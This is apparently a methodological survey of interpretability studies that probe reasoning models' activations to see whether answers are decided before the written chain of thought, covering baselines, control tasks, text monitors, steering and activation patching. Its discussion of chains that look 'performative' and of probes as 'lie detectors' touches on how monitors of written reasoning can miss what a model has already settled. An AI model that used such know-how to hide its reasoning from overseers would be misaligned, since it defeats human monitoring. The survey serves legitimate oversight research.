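David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a chain of thought would reach the correct answer, using 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. After four tokens of reasoning, the probes' average ranking score was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline that used the chain's length and the uncertainty of the next token. David concluded that a model's assessment of its own success emerges within a few tokens.

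The score was lower at later positions in the chain, and David traced most of this to selection. Of the 1,500 chains available at 4 tokens, only 566 reached 512. The shorter chains were mostly for easy problems, so a larger share of the remaining chains were for hard ones. Within the easy and hard groups, accuracy stayed almost constant. The same effect can distort a plot of any probe's loss along a chain. A probe for forced answers might seem to get worse only because the easy questions have dropped out. Plotting a fixed set of questions whose chains all reach the last position avoids this, although it leaves mostly hard questions.

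Difficulty could explain much of the early score too. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so the easy group supplied 73% of its correct answers but only 18% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that a predictor using only the easy or hard label would have a ranking score of 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Both scores are well above chance, but difficulty could still contribute to them because it also varies within each group.

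Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how to separate the two influences. A ranking score compares pairs of chains, one right and one wrong. If λ is the share of these pairs that come from the same question, then

pooled score = λ × score within questions + (1 − λ) × score between questions

A predictor that uses only the question gives every chain for that question the same prediction, so its score within questions is exactly 0.5. David had one chain per problem, so λ was zero and the result came entirely from comparisons between different problems. Differences in difficulty alone could have produced it.

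Bulut then repeated the experiment as closely as public data allowed, using 256 chains that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe's pooled score was 0.849, close to David's. But on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong chains, the same probe scored 0.496 within problems, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Bulut also scored 0.873 when predicting whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 chains was correct without using the chain's text, based only on the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct.

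These results don't prove that David's probe detected only problem difficulty, because Bulut used a different model, in compressed form. Bulut's results also showed some information about the individual attempt. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems scored 0.556 within problems after 32 tokens, and three of the 22 problems had a strong signal from the start. But David's high score can now be explained without assuming that the model monitors its own reasoning.

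Kirin found a clearer signal when comparing chains of reasoning for the same question. Given one right and one wrong chain for the same logic puzzle, the probe rated the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs after 48 tokens. A TF-IDF classifier did so in 75% of them. In most of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong chain gave its answer sooner. The probe did well only on those pairs (76%, against 52% on the rest), so it may have been detecting how quickly the model was reaching an answer.

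Limiting the length of chains can also create a false signal. When Kirin limited arithmetic chains to 224 new tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, the model was right in 94.2% of the chains that gave a readable answer. A probe trained on labels from the shorter limit would partly predict which chains finish. David's 512-token limit may also have affected some of the long chains.

For a probe that predicts an option, the corresponding shortcut is to predict the answer that the question usually leads to. If several chains are written for each question, the baseline for each chain is the distribution of answers over the question's other chains. A predictor that uses only the question can't do better than this baseline, so a probe with a lower loss on new questions must be using information from the particular chain. If all the chains for a question end at B, the baseline loss is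 zero, and the question can't help distinguish the explanations. The same comparison works for forced answers, as long as all the chains stop after the same number of sentences.

If only one chain per question is available, a baseline trained on features of the question is a weaker substitute. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the question's year, topic, length and keywords. In the paper's example, a dataset mixes easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training. A probe for correct answers could do well there by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure older questions, which the model also gets wrong, breaks the link between date and correctness.

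### Control tasks, shuffled labels and grouped splits

Researchers also need to know how much a probe could achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same probe to predict it. Every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled an adverb. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

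On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the neural network's was 4.5. The neural network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels. Accuracy and selectivity can also favor different layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

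However, a probe can succeed on a control task for more than one reason. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that predicted random labels with 74.48% accuracy, which made it look the least selective of those compared, though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the word, and the activations encode the word, so the accuracy is partly due to the activations.

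For an answer probe, the natural control is to assign each question a random letter and use it as the label for every token in that question's chain. If the training and test sets are split by token, the probe will score well on this control by recognising questions. If they are split by question, nothing the probe memorised applies to the test questions, so its loss should be no better than the baseline. A lower loss means information has leaked between the two sets.

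Forced answers need a different shuffle because they change along the chain. Shuffling the labels one by one would destroy any letter preference that depends on a sentence's position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another. In one of its tasks, always guessing from the position gave an accuracy of 0.2423, the shuffled controls averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, and the real probes reached 1.000. In the previous section's example, where the preferred letter changes halfway through the chain, a probe trained on whole shuffled sequences could still reach a loss of 0.639 nats by reading the position, but with individually shuffled labels it could do no better than 0.949. The fair comparison for a real probe is 0.639. It makes sense to exchange labels only between chains of similar length.

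If a probe beats chance even with shuffled labels, researchers should find out why. Han and colleagues saw this with a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on a Qwen model. Their probe for the next mention had an accuracy of 0.794, but it still reached 0.426 with shuffled labels, compared with one third for a uniform guess. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which makes the next letter partly predictable without reading the activations. They did not count this experiment as support for their main result. Kirin's shuffled controls for a different probe scored between 0.33 and 0.42 against a chance rate of 0.28, for reasons that remain unclear. Each of Kirin's controls used a single shuffle, and repeating the shuffle would at least show how much the score varies by chance.

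Different chains for the same question, reordered options and paraphrases all belong on the same side of the split, but this is easy to get wrong. In earlier work, Kirin made several training examples from each question and split the examples at random, so variants of test questions ended up in the training set and inflated the results. The choice of layer can also leak information. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the one with the lowest test loss, that loss is too optimistic. *Why2Speak* selects the layer using only the training data and uses the test questions only for the final score.

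### A checklist

The order matters here, because a failure early in the list makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. Split the data by question. Keep all chains, paraphrases and reordered versions of a question together, and choose the layer and probe settings on training questions only.
2. Decide where to cut the chains without using the labels. Follow the same questions at every position, and check how many chains ran out of tokens.
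3. Confirm that each probe fits its training data, then plant a weak signal and check that the probe finds it.
4. Correct for letter preferences by subsampling or with a per-position baseline.
5. Exchange whole sequences of labels between questions, several times, and retrain the probe. Investigate any control that beats the per-position baseline.
6. Mark where the text first gives the answer, by letter or by content, and report the loss before that point separately.
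7. Fit a second probe to the next mention at the same tokens, with its own null, and compare the two where the next mention differs from the target.
8. Train text-only classifiers on the same questions and partial chains. Start with TF-IDF and then fine-tune a language model.
9. Write several chains for each question and test whether the probe beats the distribution of answers for that question. Report separately the questions that the model answers incorrectly.
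10. Test the probe on a different kind of question without retraining it.

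## Comparing the probe with what the model says

A probe that passes these checks probably detects something about the model's answer, but the text may already reveal that answer. To find out, researchers stop a chain of thought partway and predict its final answer in three ways. They run the probe on the activations up to that point. They make the model answer immediately (a forced answer). They also have a second language model, called a text monitor, read the partial chain and judge which option the first model seems likely to choose.

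Suppose a chain will end at B. Several patterns can appear before it does:

| Probe | Forced answer | Text monitor | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | No answer yet | The model could already answer, but the text doesn't show it |
| B | B | B | The text has given the answer away |
| B | C | No answer yet | The probe predicts where the reasoning will lead, or the interruption distorts the model's answer |
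| C | C | No answer yet | The model may be leaning towards C and revise this later |
| Unsure | B | No answer yet | The model can work out B when asked, or the probe misses it |
| Unsure | Unsure | No answer yet | The model probably has no answer yet |

The result on one question is weak evidence, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The patterns become informative when they hold on average over many questions.

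### R1 and GPT-OSS on easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues made this comparison on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and on GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam benchmark, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Both sets have four options per question. They trained an attention probe for each layer on MMLU chains cut off at random points, then tested it on 528 other MMLU questions and, without retraining, on 157 GPQA questions. They report results for the layer with the best accuracy, which slightly overstates how well the probe performs.

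The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions were not to solve the question, to treat the discussion of an option as neutral, and to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. Each "N/A" lowers the monitor's accuracy because it can't match the final answer. Gemini could probably answer many MMLU questions itself, and its answers would often match R1's. The gap between probe and monitor therefore measures how much the model's text disclosed. It doesn't show that the activations contain something a capable reader of the question couldn't predict.

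On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were far ahead of the monitor from the first step of reasoning, and the monitor then caught up. On GPQA, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative, though they say in a summary of the work that they don't mean to ascribe deception to the models.

To put a number on it, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy along the chain and compared the slopes:

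performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|, averaged along the chain

If position runs from 0 to 1, a curve's average slope is its end value minus its start value. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.92. The average slopes are 0.15 and 0.57, so performativity is about 0.42, which equals the gap at the start (0.45) minus the gap at the end (0.03). Two curves that rise in parallel have a performativity of zero however far apart they are, so a low value means only that the gap stays nearly constant.

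| Model and questions | Performativity (probe) | Performativity (forced answer) | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, because GPT-OSS's value on GPQA is still about half its value on MMLU. The probes transferred imperfectly to GPQA, where their accuracy averaged 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. But forced answers, which need no trained probe, put the two sets of questions in the same order, so poor transfer can't fully explain the contrast.

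The last two columns describe a practical use of the probe. For R1, a program stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe gave one option a probability of 95%, and submitted that option. This works because the probe was well calibrated on R1, though on GPT-OSS it was overconfident about GPQA. R1's 100.8% shouldn't be read as an improvement, because a difference this small on 157 questions could easily be chance. Since the program submits the probe's choice, the savings show that the model's final answer was predictable, but not that the model would have given the same answer if stopped at that point.

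Smaller models seemed less performative. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four distilled versions of R1, and the average accuracy of the best probe rose with size:

| Parameters | Average probe accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (the original R1) | 88.0% |

They infer that the same questions are harder for a small model, which therefore needs more of its written reasoning. That is plausible, but the probes failed at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because training was unstable, and the 32-billion-parameter model had similar problems. The forced answers from these two models were also odd, matching the final answer less often in the second half of the chain than in the first. A model interrupted while it is examining option D may simply name D, which is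 one more reason not to treat the forced answer as the model's true state.

The probe's confidence can also be compared with written signs of doubt. In 215 of 522 R1 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, against 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. These differences of about a factor of two are far too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. Question difficulty could also explain the differences, because a hard question both lowers the probe's confidence and gives the model more to reconsider.

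### What an attention probe can add up

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of probe. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU responses, the attention probe predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, while a linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, which is about chance level here.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1 doesn't maintain its answer at every token. Their result counts against the simple view that every activation represents the current answer in the same direction. But the model doesn't need to store its answer that way, because its attention layers can retrieve information from earlier tokens when processing later ones. The activation at a comma in the middle of a sentence may therefore contain no information about the answer, even if the activation at the last token of the prompt contains a lot.

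The linear probe might also have done better with different training settings. It used the settings that worked best for the attention probe, whose accuracy on the same activations ranged from 25.5% to 88.0% across the nine settings tried. Linear probes for particular kinds of token, each tuned separately, would be a fairer test of whether single activations hold the answer.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why pooling activations helps. Each activation compresses and filters what came before it, so a probe that combines many of them can recover information that no single one retains. This helps with prediction but is a problem for claims about belief, because the probe may combine evidence that the model hasn't combined.

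An attention probe gives token i a weight α_i, and the weights sum to 1. The score for option k is then

z_k = Σ_i α_i (w_k · x_i) + b_k

where x_i is the activation, w_k is the set of weights for that option and b_k is a constant. In effect, each token votes. Suppose a chain has ruled out A at one token, B at another and D at a third. Each of these activations contributes −6 to the score of the option it rules out and zero to the others. With equal weights and no constants, the pooled scores are −2 for A, B and D and 0 for C, so C gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3e⁻²) = 0.71. Read separately, none of the three activations would give C more than about a third. The probe has completed the elimination, whether or not the model has.

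Random labels have no connection to the question, so no computation on the activations could predict them for new questions. A probe that added up evidence itself would therefore fail this control too. So the failure isn't evidence that the probe reads out information rather than computing it, as Boppana and colleagues take it to be.

Such a probe can only do simple computations, though, such as taking a weighted vote; it couldn't divide 6,000 by 50. The forced answers are also somewhat reassuring, because at the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU, they were right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. So R1 could usually combine the evidence itself when asked, but this doesn't show whether it had already done so in the uninterrupted run.

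It also matters how much of the text the probe can use. Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the early answers on the 7 billion parameter distilled R1 with an attention probe limited to the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its accuracy was 0.294, against 0.267 for always guessing the most common letter, and it reached 0.915 only at the end. The probes that Boppana and colleagues trained could use everything from the start of the prompt. Their high accuracy midway through a chain may therefore come partly from activations at the question, which stay available to the probe even if the model no longer uses them. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a suspicion, but hiding the prompt from the probe could test it.

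### How far ahead single activations predict

Probing single tokens can work. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read one activation at a time with a small nonlinear network, then passed its output through the model's final layer to get a prediction. They used two models and 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems per task. One model was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, expecting it to plan as far ahead as a model could.

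In the Parity task, the model has to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts as it goes. On the specially trained model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one. On Qwen3-32B, it gave 0.51 and 0.94. Neither model could do much better than guess without reasoning, so the probe probably had no correct answer to find before the count was finished.

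However, the model may have made an early guess even when the probe gives a probability near one half. If that guess is as likely to be wrong as right, it doesn't help predict the final answer, so training on final answers doesn't teach a probe to report it. A probe trained on forced answers could still detect the guess.

On everyday knowledge questions and on MMLU, the probes found the answer early, often within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse gist, mainly because the early probe picked the correct option less often than the model did when it answered at once without reasoning. But we would expect the probe to score lower even if the model had its answer ready, because the probe gets a single activation, while a model that answers at once can use all its layers and every token of the question.

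In another test, the model skipped its reasoning when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the everyday knowledge questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. The written reasoning evidently made little difference to the result on questions where the probe could read the answer almost at once.

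These findings help explain why the probes on Gemma-3 27B in *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* stayed near chance until close to the end of the chain. They were linear probes on single tokens, the type that failed on R1 even with several thousand training questions. They also had far less training data, only about 333 of the 500 questions in each of the three rounds of cross-validation. And they were applied only to the last 100 tokens of each chain, whereas Xu and colleagues found their early signals near the start.

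The task may also have contributed. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which the post's author chose because it demands more reasoning than ordinary MMLU, and R1's answers to hard questions were also difficult to read early. More flexible probes did worse than the linear ones, but there were too few questions for this to be strong evidence about the activations. Probe type and data size seem the most likely explanations, because either could prevent a probe from finding an answer that was present in the activations.

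Forcing Gemma to answer these questions without any reasoning would help to decide between the two explanations. If it chose correctly on 80% of them, the probes missed an available answer, but if it managed only 50%, there was no answer for them to detect. The author proposes this comparison, along with attention probes, as the next step.

### The sentence after which the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, removed the easiest cases before they started. They dropped every chain whose question the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining chains, from three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, they forced an answer after each sentence. If p_i is the model's confidence in its top answer after sentence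 i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_(i−1)

Every chain in this set has a largest rise in confidence, so finding one is not evidence of a sudden change unless it is much larger than the other rises. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to rise suddenly rather than gradually. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the questions, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

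Scalena and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more than difficulty. This seems to conflict with the results on R1, but the two findings could both be right, because Scalena and colleagues filtered out the questions on which early answers are most common and so compared hard questions with harder ones.

They call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has almost no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered some of the numbers in reasoning chains from gpt-oss-20b on AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut the chain there, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text mattered much less, but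 altering half its numbers still changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

An early boundary also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The sentence at the boundary may be the one that states the result, such as "so x = 12", and the sentences after it may only check that result. A text monitor would detect that sentence too. This case belongs in the second row of the table above.

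The period before the boundary is more relevant to whether models revise their answers. In many of the gpt-oss-20b chains, the model gave a confident forced answer and later a different one. Chains with these mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. Separate chains for the same problem also tended to include the same mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

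The mid-guesses may be intermediate results of a calculation, although they look like a series of hypotheses that the model considers and rejects. If we interrupt a calculation after 60 × 100 = 6,000 and ask for the final answer, the model may put 6,000 in the box because it is the latest number. Intermediate values recur whenever a model solves the same problem the same way, which would explain the high overlap. One could check this by counting how many mid-guesses are intermediate results in the text just before them.

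Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes to classify sentences by whether the model had no confident answer, a temporary answer or its final answer after each one. On new mathematics problems, the probe detected the shift to the final answer within two sentences in 92% of chains from gpt-oss-20b, 98% from Qwen3-14B and 62% from Gemma 4. Stopping gpt-oss-20b on this signal kept 89% of its accuracy with 39% fewer tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of its accuracy with 26% fewer tokens. The probe also worked fairly well on other kinds of question. A text-only classifier would be a good baseline, because a stated result followed by "let me double-check" strongly suggests that the answer is final.

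### Forecasts that barely change

Sarfati and colleagues studied models trained to forecast real events, such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with the help of news articles in the prompt. (Two of them also worked on the R1 study, so the two results are not fully independent.) With the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, they compared forced answers given before any reasoning with answers given after full reasoning. The forced answer matched the model's usual final answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of newer questions. Ranking the questions by the model's stated confidence gave nearly the same order before and after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

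The remaining third of the questions may not all involve revisions, because forecasting answers are free text and the smaller model in the family often gave different answers from one run to the next. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Probes on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model predicted whether a forecast would turn out right, with a ranking score of about 0.76 by the end of the prompt. The same model was right on 86 to 94% of questions when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on 26 to 33% otherwise. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether the prompt contains a likely answer, even if the model had not chosen one.

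Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe with the model's words more directly by removing one article at a time. In 460 cases, this changed the model's stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's prediction moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases, so the researchers describe the probe as a lie detector.

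That name is too strong for the evidence. The study measured changes in the reasoning by word and character overlap, which can miss a small but decisive edit. It also averaged only three completions per prompt. If stated probabilities vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.08, so a shift of 0.05 could be noise. The probe's output would probably reflect some of that noise, because the probe reads activations from the same completions. The result suggests that a probe can detect changes that comparing the texts misses, but not that the model concealed them.

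### From decodable to decided

The question itself can make an answer predictable, so these early answers may not all be early decisions. Xu and colleagues found a clear case of this when they predicted the length of a model's reasoning from its first tokens. Their predictions were accurate for Parity, but this need not reflect planning, because a longer sequence of digits takes longer to count and the model can see how long the sequence is. The predictions were poor on a task where the length depended on a path that the model had yet to trace.

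Probes could predict R1's final answer to MMLU questions better than chance while the model was still processing the prompt. When a question asks about a well-known fact, the activations at option B may only reflect that B fits the question. An attention probe can compare the activations across the options and predict the final answer before the model has done anything we would call deciding.

Agreement between early forced answers and final answers has a similar weakness. Suppose a model is right with probability a₁ when it answers at once and a₂ after reasoning, and the reasoning starts from scratch without using the first answer. If errors are spread evenly over the other options, the two answers to a question with K options agree with probability

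a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1)

With four options, an easy question with a₁ = 0.85 and a₂ = 0.95 gives 81% agreement, and a hard one with a₁ = 0.40 and a₂ = 0.70 gives 34%. Early agreement would therefore be high on easy questions and low on hard ones even if no early answer ever influenced the reasoning. Either an early decision or two independent attempts at the same question would produce the contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

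Wrong answers are better evidence, because knowing the correct answer doesn't help predict them. The attention probe that Han and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B matched the model's wrong answers far more often than the correct ones, although they measured this over the whole chain rather than at its start. The forecasting models' tendency to repeat the same wrong answer is similar evidence, because two independent free-text attempts would seldom make the same mistake by chance. However, one misleading article in the prompt could lead to the same mistake both times.

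Questions on which the early forced answer differs from the final answer would further distinguish the explanations. A probe that reads the model's current leaning should match the forced answer at the early position, while one that forecasts the end of the chain should match the final answer. If both answers are wrong, neither match can be explained by the probe tracking the correct answer.

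## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that matches the forced answer on such questions could still be reading information that the model doesn't use in its reasoning. Its test loss depends only on the activations and the labels, so it would be the same even if the later layers ignored everything the probe relied on. Suppose two numbers in an activation, x₁ and x₂, are both 1 when the model leans towards B and 0 otherwise, and the later layers read only x₁. A probe on x₂ has zero loss, but changing x₂ doesn't change the output.

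Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a possible real case of a model not using what a probe reads. They tested Gemma-2-9B on a task that requires keeping track of nested brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth with 82.0% accuracy, but the model solved 0.0% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. They conclude that the model encodes the depth but doesn't use it to produce the answer. They may be right, but they didn't change any activations in this comparison, so the model may instead have used the depth correctly and gone wrong at a later step.

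Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes by deleting that information, pushing the activation towards another answer, or replacing the activation with one from a different run.

### Deleting the information

Elazar and colleagues (2021) call the deletion test amnesic probing. The simplest way to delete a direction v from an activation h is to subtract the part of h that lies along it:

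h′ = h − ((v·h) / (v·v)) v

Afterwards, v·h′ is zero for every question, so a probe that reads only along v can do no better than predicting the label frequencies. With three options, a linear probe reads two directions, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores, and the researcher has to delete both. A newly trained probe may still predict the answer from other directions in the activation. If it does, the researcher deletes those too, and continues until a new probe's test loss is no lower than the baseline loss.

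If the model's answers change after the deletion, it was probably using something the researcher deleted, though not necessarily the answer. Suppose the model represents "this option is plausible" along a direction at 60° to v. Deleting v then weakens the plausibility signal by a quarter (cos² 60° = 0.25), which may be why the answers change. A common control is to delete the same number of random directions. A stricter one is to delete another property that probes read equally well but is unrelated to the answer.

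If the model's answers stay the same after a deletion, the model may have had another copy of the deleted information. A linear deletion leaves nonlinear copies in place, and in a chain of thought the text is also a copy. Once the model has written "60 × 100 = 6,000", deleting the product from one activation has little effect, because attention can retrieve it from the tokens. Elazar and colleagues found that deleting a property did not always make word prediction much worse. This could mean that the model didn't use the property, or that it had other ways to get it.

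### Pushing activations towards another answer

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

If v separates "yes" from "no", a positive α should make "yes" more likely and a negative α should make "no" more likely. The probe's weight vector, the obvious choice for v, can point far from the direction in which the average activations for the two answers differ. Suppose the first number in an activation is s + 3n and the second is n, where s is the signal and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts three times the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −3). The average activations for the two answers differ only in the first number, so the direction between them is (1, 0). The cosine between these directions is 1/√10 = 0.32, and steering along the weights would mostly change the second number, which contains only noise.

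Real probes show the same problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of 150 linear probes with the direction in which each probe's two classes differed. The median cosine was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Finding no effect from steering along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used the difference between averages instead. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they saved the activation at the last token before the chain of thought on 500 training questions. They then subtracted the average activation for chains that ended in "no" from the average for chains that ended in "yes" to get the direction w. They randomised which letter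 stood for "yes", so a preference for one letter could not produce w.

The same w served as a probe, which scored each test activation by its cosine with w:

| Task | Ranking score across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

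The scores were lowest on the logic questions, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy the most. (They are for the best layer on the test questions, so they are slightly too high.)

To test whether a model uses what the probe reads, Cox and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and added αw to the activation of every token it generated, with α ranging from −20 to 20. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because the random vectors flipped fewer of their answers. The random vectors' flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, as we would expect if they disrupted the model so much that its answers became random.

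This is good evidence that w affects the answer in a way that a random vector doesn't. But a random vector is a weak control. In 2,500 dimensions, its typical overlap with any particular direction is about 2% (1/√2500), so it barely changes any single feature the model relies on. The yes-minus-no direction from an unrelated task would be a better control, because it would show whether w represents the answer to this kind of question or only a general tendency to say yes.

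Cox and colleagues acknowledge a bigger problem. They continued steering through the tokens that state the final answer, so the steering may have biased those tokens directly, without changing any answer the model had computed earlier. Stopping the steering before the answer phrase would separate the two effects.

The steered reasoning offers some further evidence. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the wrong answer that this implied, so steering had changed the argument as well as the final answer. Cox and colleagues take such coherent false arguments as a sign that the model's reasoning ability was intact. But in a sample of 200 flipped responses classified by GPT-5-mini, only 47 had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it. In 148 the conclusion didn't follow; 40 of these had true premises and 108 had a false one.

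Cox and colleagues also tried GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its probe scored above 0.9 on the anachronism questions, yet steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random vectors did. They suggest that such a model depends more on what it writes than on its early answer. But w may also have been the wrong direction to push in this model, and we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

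### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching swaps an activation for one that the model produced on a different input. If the output changes to match the other input, something in the swapped activation caused the change. The inserted activation is one that the model can produce, unlike a strongly steered one. The drawback is that the swap brings in everything that the activation encodes, not only what the probe reads.

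The arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues shows how this can confuse the interpretation, partly because its conclusions changed between versions. An early version, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded that models solve one-step subproblems before they start writing and harder ones as they write. The version published in 2026 concludes that models compute every value they need while writing. Both versions used problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, and some problems also contained an unneeded variable C.

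| Probe accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B before the chain of thought | Early version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| B (one step) | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A (two steps) | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C (one step, not needed) | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The drop is most likely due to a stricter split. In the published version, an expression such as 2 + 3 never appears in both the training and the test problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would contain each of them about 90 times. In the early version, a probe could therefore learn that activations following "2 + 3" have the label 5, even if the model had not computed the sum.

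The interpretation of C also changed. The early version inferred that models work out every variable, needed or not, while the published version suggests that they may skip those they don't need. The evidence for skipping is weak, because in the same problems B was only slightly easier to read than C before the chain began (47.7% against 43.7%). B became easy to read during the chain, where the model writes it down.

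In the early version, Kudo and colleagues also swapped activations at two tokens near the end of the problem, where the probe could read B. The replacements came from a problem with a different last number, such as 2 + 3 instead of 2 + 4. When Qwen2.5-7B then wrote its own chain of thought, its final answer was correct for the other problem in all 2,000 cases. When the researchers made it continue from the original chain of thought, the final answer never changed, so the swapped information reached the answer only through the text.

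The swap may have transferred one of the numbers being added rather than the sum. The swapped tokens seem to include the number that differed between the two problems, so the model may have copied a 3 into its chain in place of a 4 and done the addition there. In that case, the probe and the swap targeted different information in the same activations.

For the published version, Kudo and colleagues swapped one equation and four layers at a time, kept the chain of thought fixed, and let the model generate only one token. Swaps in the problem had little effect on the final answer, while swaps in the chain had a strong effect. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the equation "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the chain, but hardly at all on the same equation in the problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain is faithful to the answer. The results are decent evidence that the answer depends on recent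 text. But the fixed chain repeats the equation, so the model can answer without using the problem directly, and fixing the chain also rules out any influence of the problem on what the model writes. The swap results in the two versions are compatible. The main change was in what the probes found before the chain began.

### Moving activations from a chain of thought into a direct answer

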